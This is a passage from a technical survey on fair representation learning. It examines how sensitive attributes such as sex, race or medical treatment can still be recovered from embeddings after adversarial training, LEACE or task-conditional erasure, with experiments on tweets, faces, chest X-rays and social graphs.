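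Equal opportunity is the constraint that works in both models. It requires equal true-positive rates but does not restrict false-positive rates. The bias affects B's positive examples at random, so those that remain are still typical, and the best classifier has the same true-positive rate on them as before. If B is at most a quarter of the population and the best classifier is wrong less than a third of the time, the classifier that is most accurate on the biased data under this constraint is also the best one on the true data. This holds even if nearly all of B's positive labels have been changed. Equalized odds works when examples are missing but fails when labels are changed, for the reason given in the loan example.

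Blum and Stangl state that demographic parity fails in both models, but their argument establishes this only for missing examples. If half of each group is truly positive and half of B's positive examples are missing, the best classifier approves half of A and a third of the remaining members of B, which violates parity. Changing labels doesn't alter who is in the data, so the best classifier still approves equal shares of the two groups. In the loan example, if the 100 misrecorded borrowers are a random third of B's reliable ones, approving all 600 reliable borrowers gives fewer recorded errors than any other rule that satisfies parity, so requiring parity corrects for the biased labels.

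It matters that the errors are random, because otherwise the 100 misrecorded borrowers could be exactly the people in B whom the three-value code marks "middle". "Middle" would then mean "reliable" in both groups, and the bank should approve everyone with that code. But approving or rejecting the people in B coded "middle" would produce the same number of errors according to the records, so the bank would have no reason, based on the records, to approve them.

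*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) tested how much biased labels matter by changing some of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative. It found that changing even a small share had a sizeable effect on fairness, considerably larger than the effect of having too few records from the group.

#### Accurate records of unjust circumstances

The records can also be accurate but show an unjust difference. In the second half of Binns's example, women repay less often because more of them are single parents. Hertweck and colleagues reconstruct an argument that covers both cases. It holds that people aren't responsible for a lender's bias or for the circumstances they were born into, so neither should count against them. On this view, parity may be right even though some of the additional loans will go unpaid. The 20-point bound then reflects a real loss, and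 the question is whether lenders should bear it.

The argument suggests the rule that one should enforce parity if and only if the groups have equal innate potential and the observed difference comes from mismeasurement or unjust circumstances. Hertweck and colleagues point out that people who accept this rule will still disagree about which circumstances are unjust. Some philosophers, for instance, see nothing unjust in the advantage children get from bedtime stories. Hertweck and colleagues also give counterexamples to the rule, and conclude that knowing a difference is unjust isn't enough to decide whether to enforce parity.

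Parity is also an imprecise correction. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends it when the label is untrustworthy, but calls it misleading when the true base rates differ. If only half of the 20-point gap came from bad records, the true rates would be 60% and 50%, and under parity the two groups' error rates against the true labels would add up to at least 10 percentage points. Parity also allows the careless hiring that Barocas and colleagues describe, and *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) warns that an organisation might deliberately pick unqualified people and later use their failures to justify discrimination.

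A more direct approach is to model how the labels became biased. In *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), the designer describes that process as a network of probabilities, then trains the predictor to minimise its error on the unbiased labels the model implies. Only if the description is right does this avoid a choice between parity and accuracy on biased labels. The loan records can't confirm the description, because recorded rates of 60% and 40% could reflect a real difference, 100 misrecorded borrowers, or a mix of the two. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) notes that law and practice widely rely on parity where no objective labels exist. In those cases, even the recorded rates are missing.

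## Can a newly trained attacker still recover the attribute?

Adversarial training often ends with the adversary guessing S no better than chance. This shows only that one classifier failed, and training adjusted the encoder specifically to make it fail.

The adversary may fail because its capacity is limited. A logistic-regression adversary, for instance, can't find the group in the spread code. Another reason is that the encoder keeps changing. Suppose an encoder gives everyone in group A the value 1 and everyone in group B the value −1, and the adversary learns to guess "A" for positive values. If the next update swaps the signs, the adversary is wrong about everyone until it relearns the rule, and then the signs can swap again. Over training, it may be right only half the time, even though Z determines the group at every step. Real encoders change more gradually, but they can change along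 hundreds of dimensions.

A better test freezes the encoder and then trains a new classifier, usually called an attacker, from scratch.

### Text representations after adversarial training

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran this test on tweets. Their encoder, a small recurrent network, learned either to predict a tweet's sentiment or to detect whether the tweet had mentioned another user. An adversary with one hidden layer tried to predict dialect (as a proxy for race), gender or age group, and gradient reversal trained the encoder against it. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same tweets. All labels were balanced, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

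| Task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy without adversarial training (%) | Attacker's accuracy after adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Dialect | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention | Dialect | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention | Age group | 59.4 | 57.3 |

The adversary's accuracy was around 50% in every case. For sentiment and dialect it was 49.0%, 7 points below the attacker's. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker's accuracy rose to 59.7%. New attackers also recovered the attributes from the encoder's own training tweets, with accuracies between 58.1% and 64.3%, so overfitting doesn't explain the failure.

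Training the encoder against five adversaries at once reduced the attacker's accuracy at predicting dialect from 56.0% to 54.8% on the sentiment task, but with ten adversaries the encoder could no longer learn the task. When sentiment and dialect were correlated in the training data, larger adversaries made the leakage worse. The attacker reached 60.6% accuracy when the encoder had been trained against the standard adversary, and between 63.8% and 69.4% when it had been trained against larger ones.

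Some people may be much more exposed than an average accuracy of 56% suggests. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment experiment with ten separately trained encoders, each with its own attacker. At least nine attackers agreed on 946 tweets, and their prediction was correct for 776 of them (82%). A recipient with only one encoder couldn't combine attackers in this way, but the result suggests that leakage was concentrated in certain tweets.

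Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, questioned how general these patterns were in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). They repeated the gender and age experiments and tested the attackers on authors who were not in the training data. After adversarial training, the attackers' accuracy was 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age, still significantly above chance. On blogs, hotel reviews, social media posts and tweets from other collections, the same attackers mostly fell to about 50%, although they reached 55.1% for age on the blogs. Attackers on encoders without adversarial training also fell to about 50%. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the attackers had learned correlations specific to the original sample.

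This is a good reason to test attackers on new people, but it doesn't show that S was absent from the representations of the blogs and reviews. Barrett and colleagues did not train new attackers on those texts, so they tested only whether the old attackers' rules carried over. They also didn't retest dialect, which had leaked most. And a recipient who knows S for some people in a shared dataset can train an attacker on them and use it on the others, even if its rule wouldn't work on other datasets.

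*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that newly trained classifiers could still recover attributes after adversarial training, although stronger adversarial training usually made this harder.

### Attributes that a model learns without being asked

A model can also learn S when S has almost nothing to do with its task. Song and Shmatikov (2019) call this overlearning in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*. They trained small networks for simple tasks and gave an attacker the vectors from the last hidden layer, along with half as many labelled examples as the original training set contained. They repeated the attack on networks trained with an adversary and on networks trained with a penalty that limits the information in Z. The table shows the attacker's accuracy in percent.

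| Task | Attribute | Guessing | No protection | Adversary | Information penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, from a face | Race | 42.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Sex, from a face | Which of 500 people | 1.4 | 33.7 | 30.2 | 10.6 |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Kind of scene | 1.4 | 31.0 | 12.6 | 2.3 |
| Illness score, from medical records | Age range | 16.0 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 26.6 |

Song and Shmatikov conclude that such censoring can't suppress what a model has overlearned, but their results on scenes are more encouraging. With the information penalty, the attacker did barely better than guessing, while accuracy at classifying scenes as indoor or outdoor fell only from 91.4% to 89.8%.

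Their second attack, which they call de-censoring, recovers information that an ordinary attacker misses. The attacker trains a separate network to predict S from the original inputs, then trains a small network T to convert each protected Z into that network's internal vector for the same input. A classifier then predicts S from T(Z). On vectors protected by adversarial training, this raised accuracy for race from 53.3% to 59.4% and for identity from 30.2% to 40.4%. Since T receives only Z, T(Z) can't contain more information about S than Z does, so the extra information was already in Z and the first attacker had failed to extract it. The 40.4% is also higher than the 33.7% that the ordinary attack reached on the unprotected vectors, so that attack had understated the leakage there too.

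Labels for S don't help when S doesn't vary in the training data. Song and Shmatikov trained models to recognise sex using faces of only one race, then predicted race from the models' representations of faces from four groups with 60.8% to 62.0% accuracy. This was almost the same as for a model trained on all four groups. An adversary could not have prevented this, because S had only one value during training.

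### Split and erased representations

These were small networks, and most were protected by adversaries. Newer methods avoid some of the problems of adversarial training, but S often remains easy to recover. Shkabrii and colleagues trained new linear and nonlinear probes on the part of FairSplit's representation that its classifier uses. The nonlinear probe had two hidden layers of 256 units. The figures are balanced accuracies in percent, and a dash means no figure was reported.

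| Data and attribute | Guessing | Linear, unprotected | Linear, FairSplit | Nonlinear, unprotected | Nonlinear, FairSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA with frozen CLIP features, sex | 50 | 98–99 | 50–64 | – | 89–97 |
| CelebA with ResNet-18, sex | 50 | 85.7 | 88.2 | – | 94.5 |
| Adult, sex | 50 | 71.7 | 60.5 | 79.1 | 78.5 |
| UTKFace, race | 33 | 69.4 | 48.9 | 68.2 | 60.6 |
| COMPAS, sex and age group | 25 | 45.1 | 25.3 | 48.5 | 35.2 |

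In tests on CLIP features across four tasks, the split appeared to remove most of the information about sex when measured with a linear probe, but a nonlinear probe recovered nearly all of it. One possible reason is that the Gaussian kernel in the training penalty was too wide to detect nonlinear differences between the groups.

The ResNet-18 model's parity gap fell from 52.8 to 18.3 points when it predicted attractiveness, yet even a linear probe recovered sex more easily from its non-sensitive part than from the unprotected embedding. Both results are possible because a classifier for attractiveness and a probe for sex can give the same coordinates very different weights. Suppose one coordinate is 0.01 for every woman and −0.01 for every man. A task classifier whose weight on it is at most 1 can shift the groups' average scores apart by no more than 0.02, but a probe can multiply the coordinate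 by 1,000 and identify everyone's sex. Such a small coordinate would barely affect the dependence penalty, although it is unknown whether this happened in the ResNet-18 model.

*TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) guards against a similar problem in face recognition. It rescales every coordinate before the vectors reach the adversary, because the encoder could otherwise make the adversary's predictions uncertain by squeezing all the vectors together without removing the attribute. It also trains the adversary on stored vectors from earlier steps, which makes it harder for the encoder to defeat the adversary by moving S into directions that the adversary has stopped using.

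For linear erasure, He and colleagues measured how much the results depend on the test. They applied LEACE to CelebA embeddings from four image models, tried to recover the erased attribute, and averaged the results over 85 task-attribute pairs.

| Test after LEACE | AUC |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, on the data used to fit the eraser | 0.5 |
| Linear attacker, on new people | 0.538–0.554 |
| Nonlinear attacker, on new people | 0.863–0.903 |

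The first figure follows from how LEACE works. The second shows that the linear protection carried over fairly well to new people, and the third shows that the erasure did little against a small neural network. The attacker didn't need access to the eraser, only erased embeddings with known attributes for what works out at nearly 1,200 of the 8,142 people. CelebA's attributes, such as smiling, only stand in for sensitive ones, but LEACE's guarantee would give a sensitive attribute no better protection against this attacker.

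Some nonlinear erasers, including Obliviator, have held up much better.

### What recovery means for fairness and for privacy

Aalmoes and colleagues' formula also converts a probe's accuracy into a parity gap. If a vendor approves exactly the people whom a probe with balanced accuracy a assigns to group A, the parity gap is 2a − 1. A classifier using FairSplit's ResNet-18 representation can therefore have a parity gap of 89 points, although the classifier trained with the representation has a gap of 18.3. So the representation doesn't meet the original hope that a regulator could clean Z once and let anyone use it.

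A representation that reveals S may still be useful to someone who wants to make fair decisions, because a classifier doesn't have to use S just because it is available. On Adult, the eight fairness methods that Shkabrii and colleagues compared reduced the parity gap from 19.4 points to between 0.7 and 6.1. But a nonlinear probe could still predict sex from the vectors their classifiers used, with a balanced accuracy of 78.5% to 80.6%, about the same as for an unprotected model. Most of these methods target predictions and aren't designed to remove S from the representation. If one organisation controls the final classifier, it can measure the gap in that classifier's decisions and needn't worry about what a probe could recover.

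That measurement has to be repeated for each new classifier. When S helps to predict the new label, a classifier trained in the ordinary way tends to use it, even if nobody intends to discriminate. If a probe can recover S, a classifier may therefore be unfair, but the size of the gap depends on the task and the type of classifier. When Shkabrii and colleagues trained FairSplit with a nonlinear classifier for attractiveness, the parity gap was 23.1 points, larger than the 18.3 with a linear classifier but much smaller than the 53.7 with an unprotected nonlinear one.

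Anyone who receives the vectors can choose which model to attack them with, and privacy fails if any such model recovers the sensitive attribute, however the intended classifier behaves. If the encoder is public, an attacker can also run it on their own labelled records to produce as many training examples as they need. An attacker who also knows the task label can sometimes recover the attribute more accurately, as the next section explains.

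### How to test a representation

The encoder should stay fixed while several kinds of attacker train on its output, each with a reasonable search over settings. The strongest attacker's result is the one that matters, and no single kind is always strongest. In Simai and colleagues' experiments, a nearest-neighbour method beat a neural network on tweets labelled for mentions but did worse than the network on tweets labelled for sentiment. He and colleagues select between attackers on a validation set of people and report the result on other people, to avoid choosing a winner by luck. Papers that report only linear leakage need a separate nonlinear test. Pont and Garth, for example, use a linear probe to measure the "similar leakage" of different erasers in their main comparison, though they also test nonlinear probes.

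The people in the final test must be absent from the attacker's training data. Otherwise the attacker can recognise a person from another photograph and look up their sex, so the test won't show whether it can infer a stranger's sex. The data used to fit an eraser should also be separate from the test data. Öztürk and colleagues point out that identity information also limits what removal can achieve in face recognition. If a vector identifies a person exactly, it determines every fixed attribute of that person, so it can't be independent of S.

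Attack results also need a comparison with the original representation. On Adult, a balanced accuracy of 78.5% for sex is only 0.6 percentage points below the 79.1% reached without protection. Öztürk and colleagues add another control, which reduces the number of dimensions without using labels for S. If this hides S as well as the protection method does, the protection came from discarding information in general. They found only one earlier study of face vectors with such a control. In that study, removing embedding coordinates in random order hid the attribute as much as removing those chosen for their link to it.

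A representation can still do well on this demanding test. Öztürk and colleagues tested their vectors against four families of attackers, using new people and a different collection of photographs. The strongest attacker's balanced accuracy for gender was no more than 52.5%. The vectors still matched 82.4% of pairs of photographs of the same person, compared with 76.7% for the best earlier method at the same rate of false matches.

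Small tests can't establish such low leakage. Suppose an attacker is tested on 1,000 new people, half from each group, and guesses 520 correctly. The 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 49% to 55%, so its guesses could have a parity gap of up to 10 points. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus one percentage point takes about 9,600 people.

Even with unlimited test data, the failure of every attacker tested would be evidence of independence, but not proof. Suppose Z consists of 30 coin flips, with the last one set so that the number of heads is even in group A and odd in group B. Any 29 of the flips are independent of the group, but all 30 together determine it. Someone who knows the rule can identify the group by counting heads, but neural networks trained in the usual way typically fail to learn the rule from examples. An encoder is unlikely to produce exactly this pattern by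 accident, but adversarial training rewards it for encoding S in forms that are hard for a neural network to learn.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, come close to deriving a guarantee from an attack. Their method trains an encoder on one part of the data, freezes it, and trains an attacker on the same part. It then uses the attacker's guesses on the remaining data to compute a statistical upper limit on their parity gap. If this limit exceeds the gap the user allows, the method returns no representation. Luo and colleagues prove that if the attacker is the best possible one, then with the chosen confidence no later classifier will exceed the allowed gap. In practice the attacker is a trained network, so the limit covers only that network's guesses, and the claim about all other classifiers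 depends on assuming that the network is the best possible attacker. They also considered theoretical upper bounds that don't need an attacker, but found them usually too loose to be practical.

The assumption is unnecessary if Z has only a few possible values, as in the codes for the loan applicants. One can then find the best attacker by counting how often each value occurs in each group. Counting doesn't work if Z is a vector of 512 real numbers, because hardly any value occurs twice.

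## Does the attribute remain visible among people with the same task label?

The attackers in the previous section received only Z. Many real recipients also know the task label Y. For example, a vendor needs labels to train its own predictor, and a bank eventually learns who repaid. Someone who knows Y may be able to determine S completely from Z, even if Z alone reveals nothing about S.

Suppose repayment were independent of group, with 250 applicants in each of the four combinations. Let Z be the exclusive-or of repayment and group, so that Z is 0 for people in A who repay and people in B who don't, and 1 for everyone else. Half of each group has Z = 1, so Z is independent of S. But among people who repay, everyone in A has Z = 0 and everyone in B has Z = 1, and among people who don't, the values are reversed. Anyone who knows both Z and Y can therefore work out every applicant's group.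 In bits, I(Z; S) = 0 but I(Z; S | Y) = 1.

This code is useless for predicting repayment, but useful codes are no safer when Y and S are associated. As the first section showed, a Z that is fully independent of S and at all informative about repayment must then depend on the group among people with the same label.

### What the label gives away by itself

What Y alone reveals about S is the task's fundamental leakage, which He and colleagues call imputation and measure with the AUC. In the original loan population, pick one person at random from each group and rank whoever repaid higher. With probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 only the person from A repaid, with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 only the person from B did, and otherwise they tie, which counts as half. The AUC is 0.36 + 0.48/2 = 0.6. In general, the best AUC from a yes/no label alone is

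½ + ½ |P(Y = 1 | S = A) − P(Y = 1 | S = B)|,

which is a half plus half the base-rate gap.

If Z is independent of S given Y, Z adds no information about S beyond what Y provides. No attack on Z, with or without access to the label, can then predict S with a higher AUC than the best achievable from Y alone. A higher AUC therefore proves conditional leakage, but a lower one doesn't rule it out, because the attacker may have failed to use information that Z contains.

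Researchers have good reason to subtract imputation, which is what an attacker could guess from known correlations alone. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, found that such guessing beat three published attacks that try to infer people's attributes from a trained model. But the comparison is easy to misuse. Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, protected vectors that a device transmits over a noisy channel. On CelebA, with smiling as Y, an attacker identified sex from the vectors with 54.8% accuracy. Knowing only whether the person smiled would give 58.0%, so Eid and colleagues concluded that the vectors reveal no more than the task prediction. However, a different attacker in the same paper reached 57.4% using only the model's predicted labels. The model computes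 those labels from the vectors, so the attack that reached 54.8% can't be the best one on them.

He and colleagues measure conditional leakage directly by giving the attacker Y as well as Z and computing the AUC only over pairs of people with the same label. An attacker who learns nothing beyond the label scores 0.5. Accuracy is a poorer measure because it can miss this leakage. In the high/middle/low code for the loan applicants, Y and the code together identify the group of all 200 "middle" people, but the best attacker still guesses the group correctly for 600 of the 1,000 applicants, the same number as with Y alone.

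Stadler and colleagues set a much stricter standard, which covers every attribute at once. For any S whatever, adding Z to Y may raise the best attacker's chance of guessing S by a factor of at most 2^γ:

P(correct guess from Z and Y) / P(correct guess from Y) ≤ 2^γ.

They prove that if every input could have received any of the labels, a representation with I(Z; Y) greater than γ can't meet this standard. So if Z carries half a bit about the task, it makes some attribute about 1.41 times as easy to guess. This happens because when labels are uncertain, Z has to contain information about the input that the label doesn't determine. If the input determines the label, a representation that stores only Y meets the standard with γ = 0. The theorem doesn't rule out protecting one attribute chosen in advance, which is all that He and colleagues attempt.

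### Why linear guardedness can't hold both overall and within classes

Let q be the share of people with Y = 1. For each label y, let ρ_y be the share of the class with S = 1, μ_y the average of Z in the class, and c_y the covariance of Z and S within it. The law of total covariance splits the overall covariance into an average of the covariances within classes and a term for the differences between classes:

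Cov(Z, S) = (1 − q)c₀ + q c₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

Linear guardedness over the whole population makes the left-hand side zero, so

(1 − q)c₀ + q c₁ = −q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

If Y and S are associated, ρ₁ and ρ₀ differ. If Z has a linear task signal, μ₁ and μ₀ differ. When both conditions hold, the right-hand side is not zero, so c₀ and c₁ can't both be zero, and in at least one class a linear predictor of S can beat a constant guess. This is He and colleagues' main result, and it holds for any representation, whatever method produced it. SPLINCE, for example, preserves the task signal by design, so it must leave covariance with S within at least one class whenever Y and S are associated.

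After LEACE, among the loan applicants who repay, group A is at −6 and group B is at −9. Among those who don't, A is at 9 and B is at 6. The covariance between position and group membership is 0.72 within each class, but the between-class term is ¼ × 0.2 × (−14.4) = −0.72, so the total is zero. A linear attacker who knows Y can still identify everyone's group by adding 15 to the position of everyone who repaid, which puts all of group A at 9 and all of group B at 6.

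Association isn't even necessary for LEACE to leave a linear signal. LEACE removes one direction, and the two classes may differ along two.

The same algebra shows where task accuracy is lost. Suppose a linear score separates people who repay from people who don't by an average of d in each group. Repayers add 0.6d to group A's average score and 0.4d to group B's. To equalise the averages, people in A must score 0.2d lower than people in B with the same label. This narrows the gap between repayers in A and defaulters in B to 0.8d, and widens the gap between repayers in B and defaulters in A to 1.2d. The pairs with the narrower gap are more common (90,000 of the 250,000 possible pairs, against 40,000), so the ranking usually gets worse overall.

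### Task-conditional LEACE

He and colleagues respond by changing which covariance the eraser removes. Their version of LEACE deletes c₀ and c₁ and leaves the between-class term alone. With μ and Σ as the overall average and covariance matrix of Z, the map is

r(z) = z − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (z − μ),

where P projects onto the directions Σ^(−1/2)c₀ and Σ^(−1/2)c₁. It removes at most two dimensions and, like LEACE, changes the vectors as little as possible given what it must remove. Afterwards,

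Cov(r(Z), S) = (ρ₁ − ρ₀) Cov(r(Z), Y),

which is exactly the covariance with S that the link between Y and S would produce by itself.

In the loan example, the groups differ within each class only on the group feature. The map removes that direction, so everyone who repays ends up with one vector and everyone else with another. An attacker is back to 600 correct guesses out of 1,000.

Labels for Y and S are needed to fit the map, but not to apply it to a new person. Eid and colleagues also fit LEACE within task classes, but they fit a separate eraser for each class while the encoder is training, so they have to predict a new person's task label to choose which eraser to apply.

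### Chest tubes in X-rays

The main test in He et al. used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax (collapsed lung), and the sensitive attribute S was whether the image showed a chest tube. A hospital might be willing to share embeddings for diagnosis but not to disclose which patients had this treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without, so predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone gives an AUC of 0.886.

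The researchers fitted the erasers on one set of patients, trained the attackers on another and tested them on a third. Each attacker was a logistic regression or a small neural network, whichever did better on validation data. The table shows AUCs for embeddings from RAD-DINO.

| | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, attacker doesn't know the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
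| Tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear predictor | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The ordinary attack on the LEACE embeddings scored 0.804, below the ceiling of 0.886, so a custodian who compared the two would find nothing wrong. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the attacker still ranked tubes with an AUC of 0.771. This is above the leakage threshold of 0.578, which was set by shuffling the attacker's training labels to see what chance alone could produce. The ordinary attack is also a misleading way to choose between the erasers, because it makes the task-conditional version look worse even though the two leak about equally within diagnoses.

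LEACE lowered the linear predictor's AUC by 0.176, and 73% of that loss came from comparisons between images with and without a tube. The drop was largest for patients with both a pneumothorax and a tube. The AUC for distinguishing them from patients with neither fell from 0.949 to 0.614. For patients with an untreated pneumothorax, it fell from 0.886 to 0.808. Task-conditional LEACE kept these two AUCs at 0.887 and 0.854, so its advantage doesn't come only from letting the predictor use the tube as a shortcut. A neural network's AUC fell little under either method, so LEACE had mostly hidden the task information from linear predictors rather than destroyed it.

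An AUC of 0.767 within diagnoses is still far too high for anyone who needs to keep the treatment private. Like LEACE, the task-conditional version guarantees erasure only against linear predictors and only on the records used to fit it. Only 170 images show a tube without a pneumothorax, and about 100 of them were available to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. When He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the embeddings to be released, logistic regression scored 0.502 and 0.483 in the two classes after the task-conditional version, against 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE. As expected from the algebra, LEACE left a linear signal even without the error from applying it to new patients.

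The measurements are also weaker because few images show a tube without a pneumothorax. Each test set had 34 such images, and the validation sets had between one and nine, too few to choose the attacker by its performance within diagnoses. He and colleagues instead chose by overall performance, and sometimes picked the weaker attacker. With two other encoders, DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP, the chosen attackers scored 0.671 and 0.648 after LEACE, but the neural network alone scored 0.723 and 0.731. The study also covers only one pair of medical labels, and the researchers had explored these data before fixing their hypotheses.

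#### A method that increased the leakage

Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023), in *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, proposed a different way to remove information about protected attributes from chest X-ray embeddings. They regress each coordinate on age, sex and race and keep only the residuals. For one model, this reduced a linear probe's AUC for sex from 0.979 to 0.507, and the embeddings remained useful for diagnosis.

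When He and colleagues applied the method to chest tubes, conditional leakage was higher than with the original embeddings. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the neural attacker's AUC rose from 0.877 to 0.944 with RAD-DINO, from 0.814 to 0.880 with DINOv2, and from 0.803 to 0.946 with BiomedCLIP.

The repayment code, Z = Y, shows how this can happen. It reveals nothing about the group beyond what the label already does. With a single yes/no attribute, orthogonalization amounts to subtracting each group's average from its members' values, here 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. People in A then have the value 0.4 or −0.6, and people in B have 0.6 or −0.4. Both groups now average zero, but every value identifies a group. LEACE can't add information about S in this way because it computes the new vector from the old one alone, whereas orthogonalization also uses each person's S, even for new records.

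### Face photographs and the hypothesis that failed

To test how the effects depend on the strength of the association, He and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 85 CelebA pairs from the previous section, whose base-rate gaps range from 0 to 68 points. After LEACE, the average AUC within task classes was between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the image model. LEACE left between 91.5% and 97.3% of the original advantage over guessing.

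A within-class test adds little to an ordinary one on most of these pairs. The two AUCs differed by about 0.003 on average, because most of the attributes are weakly related. The difference was larger for more strongly related pairs, reaching 0.008 to 0.010 in the third with the largest base-rate gaps. Linear leakage was also higher in that third, where a logistic-regression attacker who knew Y scored 0.619 on CLIP embeddings, compared with 0.579 on average.

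He and colleagues had predicted that task-conditional LEACE would reduce the loss to linear predictors that comes from comparing people with different values of S, on average over all 85 pairs. This loss fell from 0.011–0.014 to 0.004–0.007. But after correction for twelve tests, the p-values were 0.056–0.109, so the hypothesis failed by the rule they had set beforehand. The second half of the prediction, that conditional leakage would not noticeably increase, held for all four models.

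The benefit of the task-conditional version varied fairly clearly with the strength of the association, which the average doesn't show. It eliminated about two thirds of the loss in the third of pairs with the strongest association, but did slightly worse than LEACE in the weakest third, probably because it can remove two directions where LEACE removes one. A custodian can also estimate this part of LEACE's loss beforehand. A formula that assumes normally distributed scores predicted it from the original embeddings with an average error of about 0.003.

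### Other erasers and trained encoders

Pont and Garth ran a similar test in an appendix. They kept only erasers after which an ordinary linear probe scored below 10 on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect recovery). Then they trained separate linear probes within each task class.

| Data | Task label | Attribute | Original | After LEACE | After their transformation and LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
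| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Sex | 98.6 | 95.1 | 95.8 |
| Bird photographs | Land or water bird | Background | 85.7 | 72.4 | 60.8 |
| Tweets | Mentions a user | Dialect | 61.8 | 38.1 | 30.4 |
| Online comments | Toxic | Refers to gender or sexual orientation | 51.9 | 33.4 | 10.2 |

Someone who knew whether a biography described a surgeon or a nurse could thus recover the person's sex almost perfectly from embeddings that had passed the ordinary test. This result is stronger than the chest X-ray result in that a linear probe was enough. Pont and Garth's transformation, which separates S from task information before erasure, helped on three datasets but not on the biographies.

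With the nonlinear eraser Obliviator, the score within professions on the biographies was 86.4. However, Pont and Garth did not require Obliviator to achieve full independence, and a nonlinear probe that ignored profession still scored 93.4, so we can't tell from the 86.4 how much would remain after more complete erasure.

He and colleagues tested only linear erasers and have no nonlinear eraser that works within task classes. Evidence on nonlinear methods has to come from encoders trained for the purpose. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained encoders to match the groups' distributions of Z, either overall or within each task class. They used an existing method, Fair Normalizing Flows, and widened the base-rate gap by removing half the positive examples from the group that had fewer. The table gives the AUC of the best probe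 for S and of the task predictor on two census datasets.

| Data and training | Probe for S, everyone | Probe for S, within classes | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census, ordinary | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Dutch census, matched overall | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Dutch census, matched within classes | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Adult, ordinary | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Adult, matched overall | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
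| Adult, matched within classes | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.86 |

On the Dutch data, matching the groups overall made S almost impossible to predict from Z alone, but it greatly reduced task performance and made S slightly easier to predict among people with the same label. This within-class leakage also rose on two of the other three tabular datasets. Matching within classes kept nearly all of the task performance on the Dutch data and left much less within-class leakage on both datasets.

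Two chest X-ray tasks, detecting edema and an enlarged heart, did not fit this pattern. Matching the groups as a whole reduced the probe's AUC for S from 0.98 to between 0.62 and 0.65, whether or not the probe was restricted to one task class. Parikh and colleagues leave open why the results differ between kinds of data. They also used a slightly weaker setting for the X-rays, so the matching was less complete.

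Matching within classes has a drawback that may not show up in the task AUC. Parikh and colleagues describe a disease that is more severe in one group than in the other, with a label that records only whether a patient has it. If Z has the same distribution for the sick patients in both groups, the same Z must stand for different degrees of severity depending on the patient's group. A doctor who used Z to decide how urgently to treat someone would be misled. A label with several grades of severity would let Z reflect the difference in severity, but the derivation and eraser from He and colleagues cover only yes/no labels and attributes. With more grades, this kind of eraser would have to remove more directions and estimate each one from fewer patients in each group.

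## Does the attribute leak through links between people?

The methods so far compute each person's representation from that person's record alone. Some datasets also contain links between people, such as friendships, and a graph neural network makes use of them. Everyone starts with their own features, z_i⁽⁰⁾ = x_i. Each layer then combines a person's vector with the vectors of their neighbours N(i), the people they are linked to:

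z_i⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = COMBINE( z_i⁽ᵏ⁾, AGGREGATE{ z_j⁽ᵏ⁾ : j ∈ N(i) } ).

AGGREGATE is usually an average or a sum, and COMBINE is a small trainable layer. This procedure is called message passing, or propagation. After two layers, a person's vector also depends on friends of friends.

Propagation helps with prediction because linked people tend to be alike, which is called homophily. They are often alike in sensitive attributes too. Dai and Wang (2020), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, counted the links in two samples from Pokec, a Slovak social network, with a user's region as S. More than 95% of friendships were within a region, compared with an expected 54% to 59% if region made no difference. Among 403 NBA basketball players connected on Twitter, 73% of links joined two American players or two overseas players, compared with an expected 61%.

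### Why cleaning each person's features is not enough

Suppose a feature averages +0.5 in group A and −0.5 in group B, with normal noise of standard deviation 1. If the groups are equally large, guessing "A" whenever the feature is positive is right 69% of the time. Now suppose we average the feature over a person's ten neighbours, each of whom has an 80% chance of belonging to the person's own group. For someone in A, the expected value of this average is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. The standard deviation falls to about 0.34, because the neighbours' noise partly cancels. Guessing "A" whenever the average is positive is right about 81% of the time, and more than 99% of the time with 100 neighbours.

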